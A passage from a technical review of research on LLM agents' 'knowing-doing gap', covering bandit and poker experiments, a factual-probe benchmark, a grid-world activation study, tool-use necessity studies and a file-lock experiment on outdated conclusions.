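The recount would probably also add cases. The logout click could easily fall under MAST's label for agents that fail to recognise when a task is complete, which accounts for another 12.4% of the labels. Therefore, even if the 13.2% for reasoning-action mismatch were a percentage of transcripts rather than labels, it would be neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often agents act against their own conclusions.

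## Bandit and poker experiments: does the action follow the stated conclusion?

When a game has a computable best move, researchers can check each of an agent's actions against it instead of judging whether the action looks sensible. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used such a game to measure the knowing-doing gap, the difference between how often a model works out the right choice and how often it makes it. The model worked out the right choice at 87% of steps, but made that choice in only 21% of those cases. Wang's June 2026 poker study seems to show the opposite, since its agents carried out the move they had announced at least 98% of the time. The two studies used different games and models, and they measured different steps between reaching a finding and acting on it.

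### A choice between five buttons

The game in the earlier study is a multi-armed bandit. The player faces several buttons, and each gives a random reward that varies around its own fixed average. The player does not know the averages and has 50 presses in which to collect as much reward as possible. On each press, the player must choose between the button that has given the best rewards so far and an untried one that might give more.

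The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule is a standard way to balance the two. It gives each button a score, which is the button's average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player presses it more often. The player then presses the button with the highest score. In one version, which Schmied and colleagues used to write training examples, the score is:

average reward + √(1/n)

Here n is the number of times the player has pressed the button. An untried button has an infinite score, so the player tries every button once before comparing them. One of the training examples looks like this after three presses:

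| Button | Presses | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | −1.91 | 1 | −0.91 |
| Green | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 2.41 |
| Red | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Yellow | 0 | none yet | none yet | infinite |
| Orange | 0 | none yet | none yet | infinite |

Green has given the highest reward so far, but the rule requires pressing an untried button, so the example presses yellow. Green's first reward made it look better than it was, and seven presses later its average has fallen to 0.54 over four presses, while red's has risen to 1.13 over three. Green now scores 0.54 + 0.50 = 1.04 and red scores 1.13 + 0.58 = 1.71, so the rule picks red.

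### What Gemma2 calculated and what it pressed

Schmied and colleagues measured the gap between stated conclusions and actions in Google's Gemma2 27B. They told the model to write down the UCB (upper confidence bound) rule, calculate a score for every button and act on the scores. It played 64 games of 50 presses each.

The researchers counted the model's reasoning as correct if the button with the highest score in its response was also the one with the highest true score. They did not require exact scores, because the model struggled with logarithms and square roots. By this standard, 87% of its calculations were correct. After a correct calculation, it pressed the highest-scoring button 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made what the researchers call a greedy choice, pressing the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper gives slightly different figures in other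 places, 89% for correct calculations and 64% for greedy choices.)

The remaining 21% of presses went to other buttons. Several untried buttons can tie at infinity, so some of these presses may have followed the rule, depending on how the researchers broke ties.

The researchers count a press as greedy only when the model picks the best button it has tried so far and a different button has the highest score overall. Once the model has tried every button, the best one it has tried always has the highest score. Every greedy choice must therefore have come while at least one button was untried and had an infinite score. In those cases the model needed almost no arithmetic to work out the answer, because it needed only to identify a button it had not yet pressed.

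Schmied and colleagues print a response that shows how this can happen. The model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It scored blue at 1.17 and green at 1.47, and wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores and that it would explore them later. It then wrote, "The button with the highest UCB value is green," and pressed green. Its closing explanation was that the untried buttons had priority, but that green's score was "high enough to warrant another try".

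This press meets the four conditions set out earlier. The infinite scores were in the context, no new information had changed them, and together with the instruction to follow the scores, they ruled out green. But the model named green as its choice before pressing it, so the action matched the stated choice. The mistake came earlier, when the model went from the scores to the choice.

A response counted as "knowing" if the model's scores ranked the right button highest, whether or not the model named that button as its choice. The 58% could therefore consist largely of responses like the printed one, in which the model calculated the scores, named the wrong winner and then acted on that answer. One example, picked as an illustration, cannot show how many responses were like that.

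### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller Gemma2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The training made the models more likely to repeat written reasoning and button presses that earned more reward. After 30,000 updates, both models came closer to the reward from the best possible play. The 2B model also tried more of the buttons. In games with ten buttons, the increase was 12%.

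Training also weakened the 2B model's tendency to press whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if that button gave low rewards. When the history contained up to ten repetitions of one button, the share of presses on the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%. The share stayed high when the history contained many more repetitions.

According to the paper's abstract, training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. However, the researchers measured the gap only in the 27B model, which they did not train this way, and they give no before-and-after figures for the smaller models. A model that tries more buttons might be using its scores better, or it might have learned that new buttons tend to earn rewards. The second explanation is plausible because when the researchers gave models an extra point during training for each new button they tried, the share of buttons tried rose from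 50% to 70%.

A simpler intervention, in which the harness made the agent try every button at the start, helped most. With it, the 27B model came close to the UCB rule's performance without any training. This fits the definition of a greedy choice, which can occur only while some buttons are untried.

A later study does compare the gap before and after training, though with a different method. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to draft a plan before using its tools to answer questions about scientific papers. They then gave it a bandit test with three buttons:

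| Model | Steps with correct reasoning | Right button pressed after correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before this training | 13.7% | 41.6% |
| After training | 16.5% | 50.3% |

The improvement is in the expected direction, but both models did poorly. Random pressing would hit the right button a third of the time, so 41.6% is not far above chance. The 13.7% for correct reasoning is lower than guessing the best button would give, so either the test required more than naming the right button or many responses were unusable. Either way, these figures are not directly comparable with Gemma2's 87%.

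### How a parser can create a gap

In the poker study, Wang had language models play Texas Hold'em against each other. Under one prompt, the agent had to reason step by step, write its decision on a separate labelled line and then give its action in a format the game software could read. Unlike the bandit test, this separated the announced decision from the executed action.

Wang compared the two using two parsers, small programs that extract information from text. One looked for the conclusion in the agent's free-text reasoning by searching for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and taking the last match. The other read the labelled decision line, which Wang calls a tag. The table shows how often the extracted conclusion differed from the action, with the share of responses each parser could read in brackets:

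| Model | Conclusion taken from free text | Conclusion taken from the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% (51%) | 0.7% (95%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% (76%) | 1.8% (100%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | not usable (under 1%) | 1.4% (62%) |

The free-text parser can misread sentences like Wang's example, "I could call here, but raising is stronger." The agent prefers to raise, but a parser that recognises "could call" and has no pattern for "raising is stronger" will record a call. If the agent then raises, it will wrongly appear to have announced one move and made another.

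Taking the last match does not solve the problem, because an agent may mention a rejected option last. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent writes, "I should raise, although against a more cautious player it would be best to call," and then raises. The parser matches both "I should raise" and "it would be best to call", keeps the second, and counts the agent's consistent raise as a contradiction.

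The comparison is inexact for Haiku because the 0.7% probably comes from a larger run with a different prompt, described below, in which Haiku had to fill in several labelled lines. The step-by-step prompt produced only 387 Haiku decisions, too few for the narrow margin of error that Wang gives around that figure. The different prompt could account for part of Haiku's drop, but not for Flash-Lite's, because Flash-Lite was not in the larger run.

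Some of the free-text mismatches may also have been real. An agent could argue for a call in its reasoning, then write "raise" on the decision line and raise. The tag would match the action even though neither followed from the reasoning. Reading the flagged responses would show how many were the parser's mistakes.

An earlier poker study, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), did report a knowing-doing gap. Instead of a phrase parser, it used GPT-4.1-mini to rate how well an agent's action matched its reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 2. Average scores ranged from 1.53 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.88 for o4-mini, with 20 samples of reasoning per model. The judge had to check whether the reasoning logically implied the final action, so a low score could mean either that the agent reached a decision its reasoning didn't support or that it decided on one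 move and made another.

The study's main example is inconclusive because the text and the printed response give different hands and conclusions. According to the text, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that a three and a ten made a weak hand and that folding was best, and then raised. In the printed response, the hand is a two and a ten, and the model concludes that it should raise, and does. The reasoning is poor, as it calls two cards of different suits a "suited connector", but the action follows from it.

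Dai and colleagues also built an agent that could ask a poker-solving program for the best move. They report that the agent sometimes received the program's answer and made a different move. Such cases would be clear evidence that an agent can act against an answer it has been given, but the paper does not count them.

### A rule stated and then overridden

Wang's agents did fail at an earlier step. In the larger run, Haiku had to write four labelled lines before acting: its equity (chance of winning), the pot odds, a rule and its decision. The pot odds are the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call, so paying 10 chips to join a pot of 50 gives 10/60, or 0.167. The full rule was:

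- Fold if equity is below the pot odds.
- Raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds.
- Otherwise, call.

In the hand described in the first section, Haiku called with an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167, a difference about five times the margin the rule requires for a raise. It explained that calling had a positive expected value, which was true given its numbers. The call was 10 chips, and a 42% chance of winning the 60-chip pot is worth about 25 chips, ignoring later bets. But this only shows that calling was better than folding. Haiku's reason for not raising was the hand's marginal strength, which is not a factor in the rule.

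The run produced 1,928 usable decisions. Wang checked them against a reference move, calculated with the same rule and an equity estimate from 500 simulated deals. Haiku's move differed from the reference in 731 cases, and in 653 of these all four lines were readable. They fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 37.8%, the agent's equity estimate was off by more than 0.15.
- In 33.4%, the agent's estimates were reasonable but its decision did not follow from them under the rule.
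- In 28.8%, the numbers were close to a threshold.

The middle group contains 218 decisions, about 11% of the usable decisions in the run. In 99.5% of them, the rule called for a raise and the agent chose something more cautious. Wang argues that an agent that could not compare the numbers would make mistakes in both directions, so the cause must be something else, such as hedging.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the rule calls for a raise very often. When there is no bet to match, the pot odds are zero, and the agent should raise with any equity above 0.05. Whenever the rule calls for a raise, every possible deviation is more cautious. To judge how lopsided the errors were, we would need to know how often the rule called for a fold or a call, so that the agent could have been too bold. The size of the errors is better evidence against faulty arithmetic. The agent's equity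 was on average 0.19 above the threshold for raising, a difference that is hard to misread.

Wang then tested the hedging explanation by changing the prompt. The new version told the agent to apply the rule mechanically, without commenting on the quality of the hand, and to raise whenever the numbers justified it "even with a weak-looking hand". At a table where two seats used each version, misapplications made up 13.9% of decisions with the old prompt and 6.8% with the new one. Agreement with the reference move was 60.6% with the old prompt and 68.8% with the new one. Nearly all the remaining misapplications were too cautious.

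This is good evidence that the agent could follow the rule more often than it did, but the reason for the improvement is less certain. Haiku had not worked out the rule itself, because the prompt supplied the exact wording. The original prompt told it to write the rule down but did not state that the rule overrode everything else. An agent might reasonably have treated it as one consideration among several, especially since raising with a middling hand against several opponents can be bad poker. The new prompt discouraged hedging, but it also made clear that the rule was binding.

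If the agent regarded the rule as optional, its call did not clearly go against its own conclusion. The conflict is clearest under the second prompt, where the agent departed from the rule in 6.8% of decisions even though the instruction left no room for judgement.

DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before answering, misapplied the rule in 3.1% of its usable decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku in the equivalent run. Most of its other errors came from poor equity estimates. Wang excluded about 38% of its responses because they had no readable decision line, but those would have to be very different from the rest to close the gap with Haiku.

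Wang also tried giving agents a rule without asking for written reasoning. This did not reliably bring their play closer to the reference. Haiku matched the reference move 54.6% of the time with the rule and 53.1% with a minimal prompt, while Flash-Lite did worse with the rule, at 49.3% compared with 55.9%. Wang takes Haiku's result as a sign that it knew the rule but had difficulty applying it. But the rule in the prompt was looser than the one used for scoring. Under the prompt's rule, agents were to "call or raise" if equity exceeded the pot odds, whereas the reference move was a raise once the difference passed 0.05, so an agent could follow its instructions by calling and still be marked wrong.

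### Whether the two studies conflict

The bandit and poker results are compatible when compared step by step. Gemma2's scores correspond to Haiku's equity and pot odds, and the instruction to press the highest-scoring button corresponds to the poker rule. In both printed examples, the agent had the right numbers but announced a choice that the rule excluded, then carried it out. Both agents gave a similar kind of reason, that the favoured option was good enough or the alternative not strong enough. If Schmied and colleagues had compared the button Gemma2 named with the button it pressed, they might have found as few mismatches as Wang did.

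Experiments that change the agent's reasoning also suggest that the final step, from reasoning to action, is fairly reliable. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) and *The belief-action gap in language model agents* replaced a model's reasoning with text written for a different situation, and the action tended to follow the replacement.

The two gaps still differ greatly in size. Gemma2 made a greedy choice after 58% of its correct calculations, while Haiku misapplied the rule in about 11% of its decisions. Some of this difference may come from the models. Gemma2 dates from 2024 and Haiku 4.5 from late 2025, and Dai and colleagues found that consistency between reasoning and action generally rose with model size within the Qwen2.5 family, from 1.53 to 1.78 in the simpler of their two poker games. The tasks also differ. An untried button is the right choice at every early step of a bandit game,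 so an agent that tends to return to familiar buttons will fail repeatedly. Nobody has run the same model through both tests, so the effects of model and task can't yet be separated.

The tag may also have made the poker agents more consistent, because an agent that has just written "raise" on its own line only has to repeat the word a few tokens later. Wang acknowledges that the labelled format may change behaviour compared with silent reasoning. The low mismatch rates therefore apply to agents that must state a decision immediately before acting. They do not measure how reliably an agent acts on a decision it made many steps earlier, or on one it never stated as a decision.

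Neither study shows how much these mistakes reduce an agent's results over a long task. A cautious call with a good hand may lose a few chips, while never trying the best button can lower the player's reward on every remaining press. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a benchmark that tries to measure the long-run effect, points out that much of the existing evidence comes from single decisions with a known right answer. It compares agents with a reference player that has no more information than they do, so agents don't lose credit for failing to use facts they could not have had.

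## Facts answered correctly, wrong action chosen: a benchmark and a grid world

In the bandit and poker games, the agents wrote down their numbers before they acted, so researchers could compare the two. Many agents leave no such record, but a tester can still stop one at a decision point, ask what it knows, and separately ask what it would do next. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, a benchmark from October 2026, does this for thousands of saved states. *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, from the same month, follows one model as it moves around a small grid.

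### Separate questions about the same state

Each state in the benchmark comes from a partly completed task and contains the goal, the actions so far and their results, any rules, and a list of every action the agent could take next. Nearly half of the states come from ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, where a typical task is to find an object, clean it and put it somewhere. Others come from text games, customer service and coding.

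The researchers ask a model for the next action and ask it factual questions about the same state, such as whether the last action succeeded, what the agent is holding, or whether the rules permit a certain step. The model answers each question without seeing its answers to the others. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the model gets all the facts right and whether its action is right. In one household state with 31 possible actions, a model called JEV answered every factual question correctly and still chose a wrong action.

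Such a result does not show a model acting against a conclusion it has stated, because its answers to the probes never enter the context in which it chooses an action. The model may not even have worked out the fact until someone asked.

Seventeen of the eighteen systems tested also choose without writing any reasoning. They take the list of options and return a probability for each one in a single pass. Fourteen of them, including TypeSafe AI's JEV, were built for such quick choices, and the other three are ordinary language models with their thinking turned off. Only OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reasons before it answers.

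### When the facts settle the action

Suppose a tester asks whether the process for the crashed job from the first section is running and how its log ends. Even correct answers to these factual questions don't cover whether a supervisor program restarts crashed jobs.

The benchmark's sufficiency condition detects such gaps without involving a model at all. Take all the states that have the same correct answers to the factual probes, with the goal and the rules held fixed. The probes are sufficient for this group if at least one action is right in every state in it. If the states are s₁ to sₙ, and G(s) is the set of right actions in state s, the condition is:

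G(s₁) ∩ G(s₂) ∩ … ∩ G(sₙ) ≠ ∅

The symbol ∩ gives the actions that the sets share, and ∅ is the empty set. The two probes about the crashed job fail this test. If a supervisor restarts jobs, the right action is to check later, but if nothing does, the right action is to restart the job or report the crash. No action is right in both states, so correct answers to the two probes are not enough to determine what to do. A third probe about automatic restarts would distinguish the states.

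Comparing the states two at a time is not enough to show whether one action is right in all of them. For example, the right actions might be "restart" or "report" in one state, "report" or "wait" in another, and "restart" or "wait" in a third. Every pair of states shares a right action, but no action is right in all three.

In a small artificial environment, a program can check every possible state to test whether the probes are sufficient to determine the right action. With states from real tasks, researchers can only look for counterexamples, and finding none does not prove that the probes are sufficient. Even when the probes are sufficient, correct answers show only that the model could have worked out the right action from them, not that it used them when it chose.

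### Most errors follow correct reading, and so do most decisions

Across 19,663 states, the six most accurate systems made between 73% and 85% of their errors in states where they had answered every factual probe correctly. The paper concludes that when strong systems err, they have usually read the state correctly and then chosen the wrong action.

That range says little without knowing how often the systems read correctly in the first place. GPT-6.1, the most accurate of them, had these results:

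| | Action right | Action wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts right (94.3% of states) | 84.4% | 9.9% | 10.5% |
| At least one fact wrong (5.7% of states) | 4.0% | 1.7% | 29.9% |

GPT-6.1 got all the facts right in 94% of states, and 85% of its wrong choices came in those states. If misreading had made no difference to its choices, that share would have been about 94%. Its error rate was nearly three times as high when it had got a fact wrong. The other five systems show a weaker version of the same pattern. JEV, for example, got all the facts right in 83% of states, and 73% of its wrong choices came in those states. Misreading may not cause all of the extra errors, since a long or confusing state could make both the facts and the action harder to get right.

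GPT-6.1 chose a wrong action in 11.6% of all states. If its error rate in the states it misread had been as low as in the rest, the overall rate would have fallen only to 10.5%, so better reading alone would not help much. The remaining errors must come from the choice of action, from facts that the probes left out, or from the scoring.

The scoring accounts for a large share of these errors. The researchers replayed the wrong choices in the three simulated environments and calculated how many extra steps each would add. When GPT-6.1 read the facts correctly but its choice was marked wrong, that choice was as good as the accepted answers in 34% of cases in ALFWorld, 64% in a grid game and 96% in a cooking game. Some of these choices may have been lucky, because the accepted answers rely only on what the agent had seen, whereas the replay runs in the actual environment. Still, an equally good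 choice is not clear evidence that the agent failed to use its knowledge.

In customer service, GPT-6.1 lost marks for caution. When the expected step was a tool call, usually to make a change the user had just confirmed, it wrote back to the user in 16.7% of cases and looked something up again in another 5.3%. These made up 80% of its errors there. The benchmark accepts only actions from successful recorded sessions, so it counts an extra confirmation as wrong, though checking again before changing someone's booking may be sensible.

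Faulty labels also biased the result in the opposite direction. In some ALFWorld states, the answer key gave the wrong location for the agent or an object, so a model that read the text correctly was marked wrong on that fact. Excluding those states raises the share of JEV's ALFWorld errors that followed correct reading from 66% to 71%.

The errors cluster in particular states. Fourteen of the fast systems were right in more than half of the states, but in 141 states all fourteen answered every factual probe correctly and chose a wrong action. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 40% of those 141. If each of the fourteen systems' errors had fallen at random among similar states, we would not expect all fourteen to choose wrongly in any state. The overlap suggests that something about the states is responsible. They could be hard to reason about, the probes could have missed a deciding fact, or the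 answer key could have been too narrow.

### Facts read but not combined

To rule out missing facts, the researchers generated 1,200 states in which the probes covered every fact needed to choose the right action. In each state, a household robot or a customer-service agent has a numbered list of four rules and must apply the first one whose condition holds, or take a default action if none does. The history establishes eight yes-or-no facts. Four decide which rule applies, and the other four are distractions, each suggesting a plausible action that the procedure does not call for. The researchers confirmed by computer that the four relevant facts always determine exactly one right action.

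In an invented example, rule 1 is to replace a damaged item, and rule 2 is to refund a returned one. If an item is both damaged and returned, the agent should replace it because rule 1 comes first. An agent that issues a refund has acted on a true fact but skipped rule 1.

JEV and Qwen3.8-27B, one of the ordinary language models, answered the probes about the four relevant facts almost perfectly. Their choices depended heavily on how they received the information:

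| What the model received | JEV: right action | Qwen3.8-27B: right action |
|---|---|---|
| The history | 79.1% | 79.7% |
| The eight facts without the history | 100% | 99.4% |
| The history and the four relevant facts | 97.4% | 96.7% |
| The history and the four irrelevant facts | 75.1% | 70.5% |
| The history and the model's own answers | 96.8% | 95.5% |

Both models could find the facts in the history and apply the rules to a list of facts, but they often failed when they had to do both in one pass. JEV made 251 errors when given the history alone. In 125 of them it skipped an earlier rule that applied, in 103 it acted on one of the distractions, and in 23 it took the default action although a rule applied. None of these errors involved applying a rule whose condition was false.

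A short program that applied the rules to each model's own answers did better still, choosing the right action in 99.6% of states with JEV's answers and 98.7% with Qwen3.8-27B's. This works only where someone can write the rules as code, and many tasks people give agents have no such rules.

The test with the model's own answers most closely resembles an agent that keeps notes. JEV's error rate fell from about 21% to 3% once its answers were together in its context, so here it nearly always acted on them. Cloudflare's Clef-27B was much less reliable. Its answers were correct in 1,197 of the 1,200 states, yet with those answers in its context it chose the right action only 74.7% of the time. In about 300 states, Clef chose an action that the rules and its own correct answers ruled out. These are close to contradicting actions, except that the tester's program, rather than Clef, put the answers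 into the context. The distractions seem to be the main cause, because removing them from the history raised Clef's accuracy from 59% to 92%.

Two of the strongest systems did not fit the pattern. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, chose correctly in 99.1% of states from the history alone. GPT-6.1, a reasoning model, chose correctly in 92.8%, and it had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. Most of the other errors came from misreading, and giving the model its own answers did not help because they repeated the same mistakes. Where the facts certainly settled the action, its errors came mainly from getting the facts wrong, which is the reverse of the headline result.

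Edits to customer records produced an even wider gap between answers and actions for some systems. The researchers changed one field so that the company's policy required a different tool call. JEV, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but in 83 matched cases they switched to a different call only 22% to 57% of the time.

### Missing sub-goals

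Supplying facts helped much less on the benchmark's ordinary states. Giving models the correct answers to the factual probes raised the accuracy of most fast systems by 3 to 7 percentage points, and GPT-6.1's by 1.3. Giving models their own answers could also introduce errors. This corrected 32% of the errors JEV had made after reading the state correctly, but JEV had made about five times as many right choices as errors of this kind. For JEV and three other strong systems, 2% to 4% of the right choices became wrong.

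The researchers suspected that the models lacked a sub-goal, meaning the next stage of the task, such as fetching an object or taking it to the sink. On 644 ALFWorld states, JEV chose the right action 71.6% of the time without help. Giving it a list of facts a planner would need, such as where each object was and which places the agent had already searched, added 5.3 points. Giving it the sub-goal added 16.3 points, and giving it both brought it to 92.9%. When JEV had to name the sub-goal, it was right in only 66.8% of states.

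An agent that misses a sub-goal has failed at planning, which is different from ignoring a finding. For example, an agent may know that it is holding a dirty mug, that the sink is on its left and that the shelf is on its right. Walking to the shelf contradicts none of these facts. It is wrong only because the task requires washing the mug first, and the agent has not worked out that this is the next step.

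The 16.3 points probably overstate how much poor planning contributed to JEV's errors. The researchers derived the correct sub-goal from the accepted actions, so stating it rules out many wrong options. A missing sub-goal also doesn't explain every error. In 37% of the states where JEV had chosen wrongly without help, it answered every question about the facts and the sub-goal correctly when asked separately.

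Stronger systems gained less from the sub-goal, which added about 6 points for Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B but less than 1 point for GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 named the expected sub-goal in only 35% of states but chose the right action in 95%, so it evidently did not need to divide the task as the researchers had. Extra facts sometimes lowered accuracy. When the agent had seen one needed object but not another, a list of unsearched places led Gemma to search instead of fetching the object it had already seen, and its accuracy in those states fell from 66% to 34%.

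Other work suggests that setting sub-goals is not the main obstacle for agents in general. *Multi²* (2026) describes a system for ALFWorld in which one component sets the sub-goals and another carries them out. Bad sub-goals accounted for only 2 of 54 failed runs on tasks like those in training and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones. This is compatible with JEV's result, because a competent planner had already supplied the sub-goals that JEV lacked. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites. GPT-5-nano's plans in ordinary language left out only 4.2% of the steps in the human-written plans, and turning steps into the right clicks and keystrokes was the bigger problem.

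Planning may matter more as tasks grow longer. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of web agents, in which tasks of more than about ten steps often failed because the agent drifted from its original aim or its sub-goals no longer fitted together.

### A grid world without a history

The grid-world study used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it acts. The model had to cross a nine-by-nine grid with walls, collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it received the whole map and was told whether it had the key, but it had no record of its earlier positions or moves.

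The study's main measure, the belief-action gap, does not use anything the model wrote. The researchers trained classifiers to estimate from the model's internal activations where it was on the grid, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. They then inferred how much the model valued each state from the moves it tended to make. For each of the four moves, they averaged the value of the state it would lead to, weighted by the estimated probabilities. The belief-action gap is the average for the best move minus the average for the move the model made:

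R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here T(s, a) is the state that move a leads to from state s, g is that state's inferred value, and E is the weighted average. In the paper's constructed example, the model moves right, which has an average value of 2.47, while moving up has an average value of 3.95, a gap of 1.48.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose directly from the map and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Reasoning seems to have brought the model's moves closer to its inferred beliefs and preferences, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The classifiers identified the agent's exact position in 34.8% of test cases before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards. A vaguer estimate averages over more positions, which can make the four moves look more alike and shrink the gap even if the choices are no better. The inferred values also predicted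 only 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four.

The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and made it choose a move at each one. They defined commitment as the point after which its preferred move never changed. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the model also clearly announced its move in the text, and in nearly all of them its preference had settled before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens. The model may therefore settle on a move well before it writes a conclusion about what to do.

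Text can still change the model's choice after it has committed to a move. The researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was the correct move. Even when the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95%, this sentence changed its preferred move in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of cases across all levels of confidence.

The model often changed its preferred move without any change in the accuracy of its answers about the map. Researchers found 682 changes of preferred move in a smaller set of decisions where they had also asked factual questions throughout the reasoning. In only 14 of them did any answer become right or wrong at the same moment. In 161 cases the model switched from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of these all its answers stayed correct.

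In the three failures mentioned in the first section, the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers later showed it the same map and asked, it correctly said that the way was blocked. These failures show that a model can have a simple fact available and still choose an action that the fact makes pointless. They do not show how often this happens, because they came from 13 decisions that the researchers had selected mainly for their failures. The agent's answers also came from separate questions, so they do not show that it had said the way was blocked before it moved.

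After hitting a wall, the agent stays where it was and receives the same map, with no record in its context that it tried to move. Repeated collisions with the same wall therefore can't show that the agent ignores failed attempts.

### Judging that a tool is needed, and calling it

Reasoning also appeared to close a gap in tool use. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark of 1,076 tasks, asked models which tools a task required and then, separately, let them carry out the task. Tools were needed throughout in 310 tasks and not at all in 398, and the rest combined work that needed tools with work that didn't.

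Li and colleagues calculated a gap by taking the percentage of tasks where a model judged correctly but acted wrongly and subtracting the percentage where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. A positive number means that its judgement was better than its behaviour. The table shows the gap for some of the 18 models:

| Model | Tasks that need tools | Tasks that need none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B without thinking | 42.58 | −37.18 |
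| Qwen3-235B with thinking | 1.96 | 6.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking | 10.00 | 8.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 3.87 | 33.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with thinking | 44.51 | 10.30 |

The fall from 42.58 to 1.96 applies to one model family and only to the tasks that needed tools. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons, had a larger gap on those tasks than Qwen3-235B had without thinking. On tasks that needed no tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a larger gap with thinking than without. With thinking, it correctly judged that no tool was necessary but called one anyway in 42% of those tasks.

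Qwen3-235B may also have known less than it seemed to with thinking turned off. It named almost exactly the right tools for the tasks that needed them, but it recognised only 8% of the tasks that needed none. A model that lists tools for nearly every task will look well informed whenever tools are needed. The improvement in its behaviour is easier to interpret. It both judged and acted correctly on 53% of tool tasks with thinking off and 92% with thinking on.

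In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap inside four small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. The models' calculator use did not match this need on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions. Using classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, Cheng and colleagues traced most of the mismatches to the step between representing the need internally and calling the tool.

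The models had not stated that they needed a calculator, so these are not contradicting actions either. Some of the mismatches were also harmless. Qwen3-8B had a mismatch rate of 41.7%, mostly from using the calculator for sums it could reliably do without one.

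## A file-lock experiment: conclusions that go out of date

The grid-world agent received a fresh map at every step, so it never had to work out what had changed. Agents that edit files or manage servers often have to, and a finding that was correct when the agent wrote it may be wrong a few steps later. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, October 2026) studies such outdated findings.

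### Files whose locks keep changing

The agent works in a small simulated file system with three log files and a file called report.txt. Each file is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive folder, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked at the end. It gives one command per turn and has at most eight turns.

The opening message says which files are locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands in an episode, a background job picks a file at random and toggles its lock. An announcement names the file but does not give its new state. The agent can use a turn to check the state, or work it out by taking the last state it saw for that file and reversing it once for each toggle since.

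In an invented episode, the opening message says that beta.log is unlocked and all the other files are locked. The agent lists the files, writes, "beta.log is unlocked, so I can archive it once I have checked gamma.log," and checks gamma.log. The result shows that gamma.log is locked and that a background job has toggled the lock on beta.log. beta.log is now locked, so the agent's note, still in the context, is wrong. If the agent tries to move beta.log, it breaks the rule.

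That move would not be a contradicting action, because the announcement is evidence against the note. It would have been one if the note had said that beta.log was locked, no toggle had followed, and the agent had tried to move the file anyway. Both kinds of mistake occur in the experiment.

Mouseli and Moayedi tested two small open models from the same developer, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They counted every attempt to move or delete a file that was still in the log folder. Their main measure, the violation rate, is the share of those attempts aimed at a locked file.

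### Reasoning now and keeping earlier reasoning

Reasoning before each command could let the agent work out the locks again, and keeping its earlier reasoning in the context could let it look up what it had concluded. The researchers varied these two conditions separately. Every agent could see all its earlier commands and their results, so only its earlier reasoning could be missing from the context.

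The models write in two places: a block of reasoning, and then a reply that ends with the command. The reply often includes a short note, such as "beta.log is unlocked". The table shows the violation rates:

| What the agent wrote and kept | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, sixteen turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Reasoned each turn, kept only the commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
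| Reasoned each turn, kept the replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Reasoned each turn, kept everything | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

In the eight-turn episodes, nearly all the improvement came from reasoning at the current turn. An agent that lost its reasoning after every turn did almost as well as one that kept it all. Qwen3-8B also completed the whole task in about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without, so the reasoning agents were not simply avoiding moves. Reasoning lowered the violation rate in Qwen3 models of every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

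In longer episodes, with sixteen turns and seven toggles, keeping earlier reasoning did lower Qwen3-8B's violation rate, from 4.6% to 1.7%. Keeping only the replies made no difference. On the shorter task, keeping the reasoning raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 53% to 65%, apparently because the agent locked report.txt more often.

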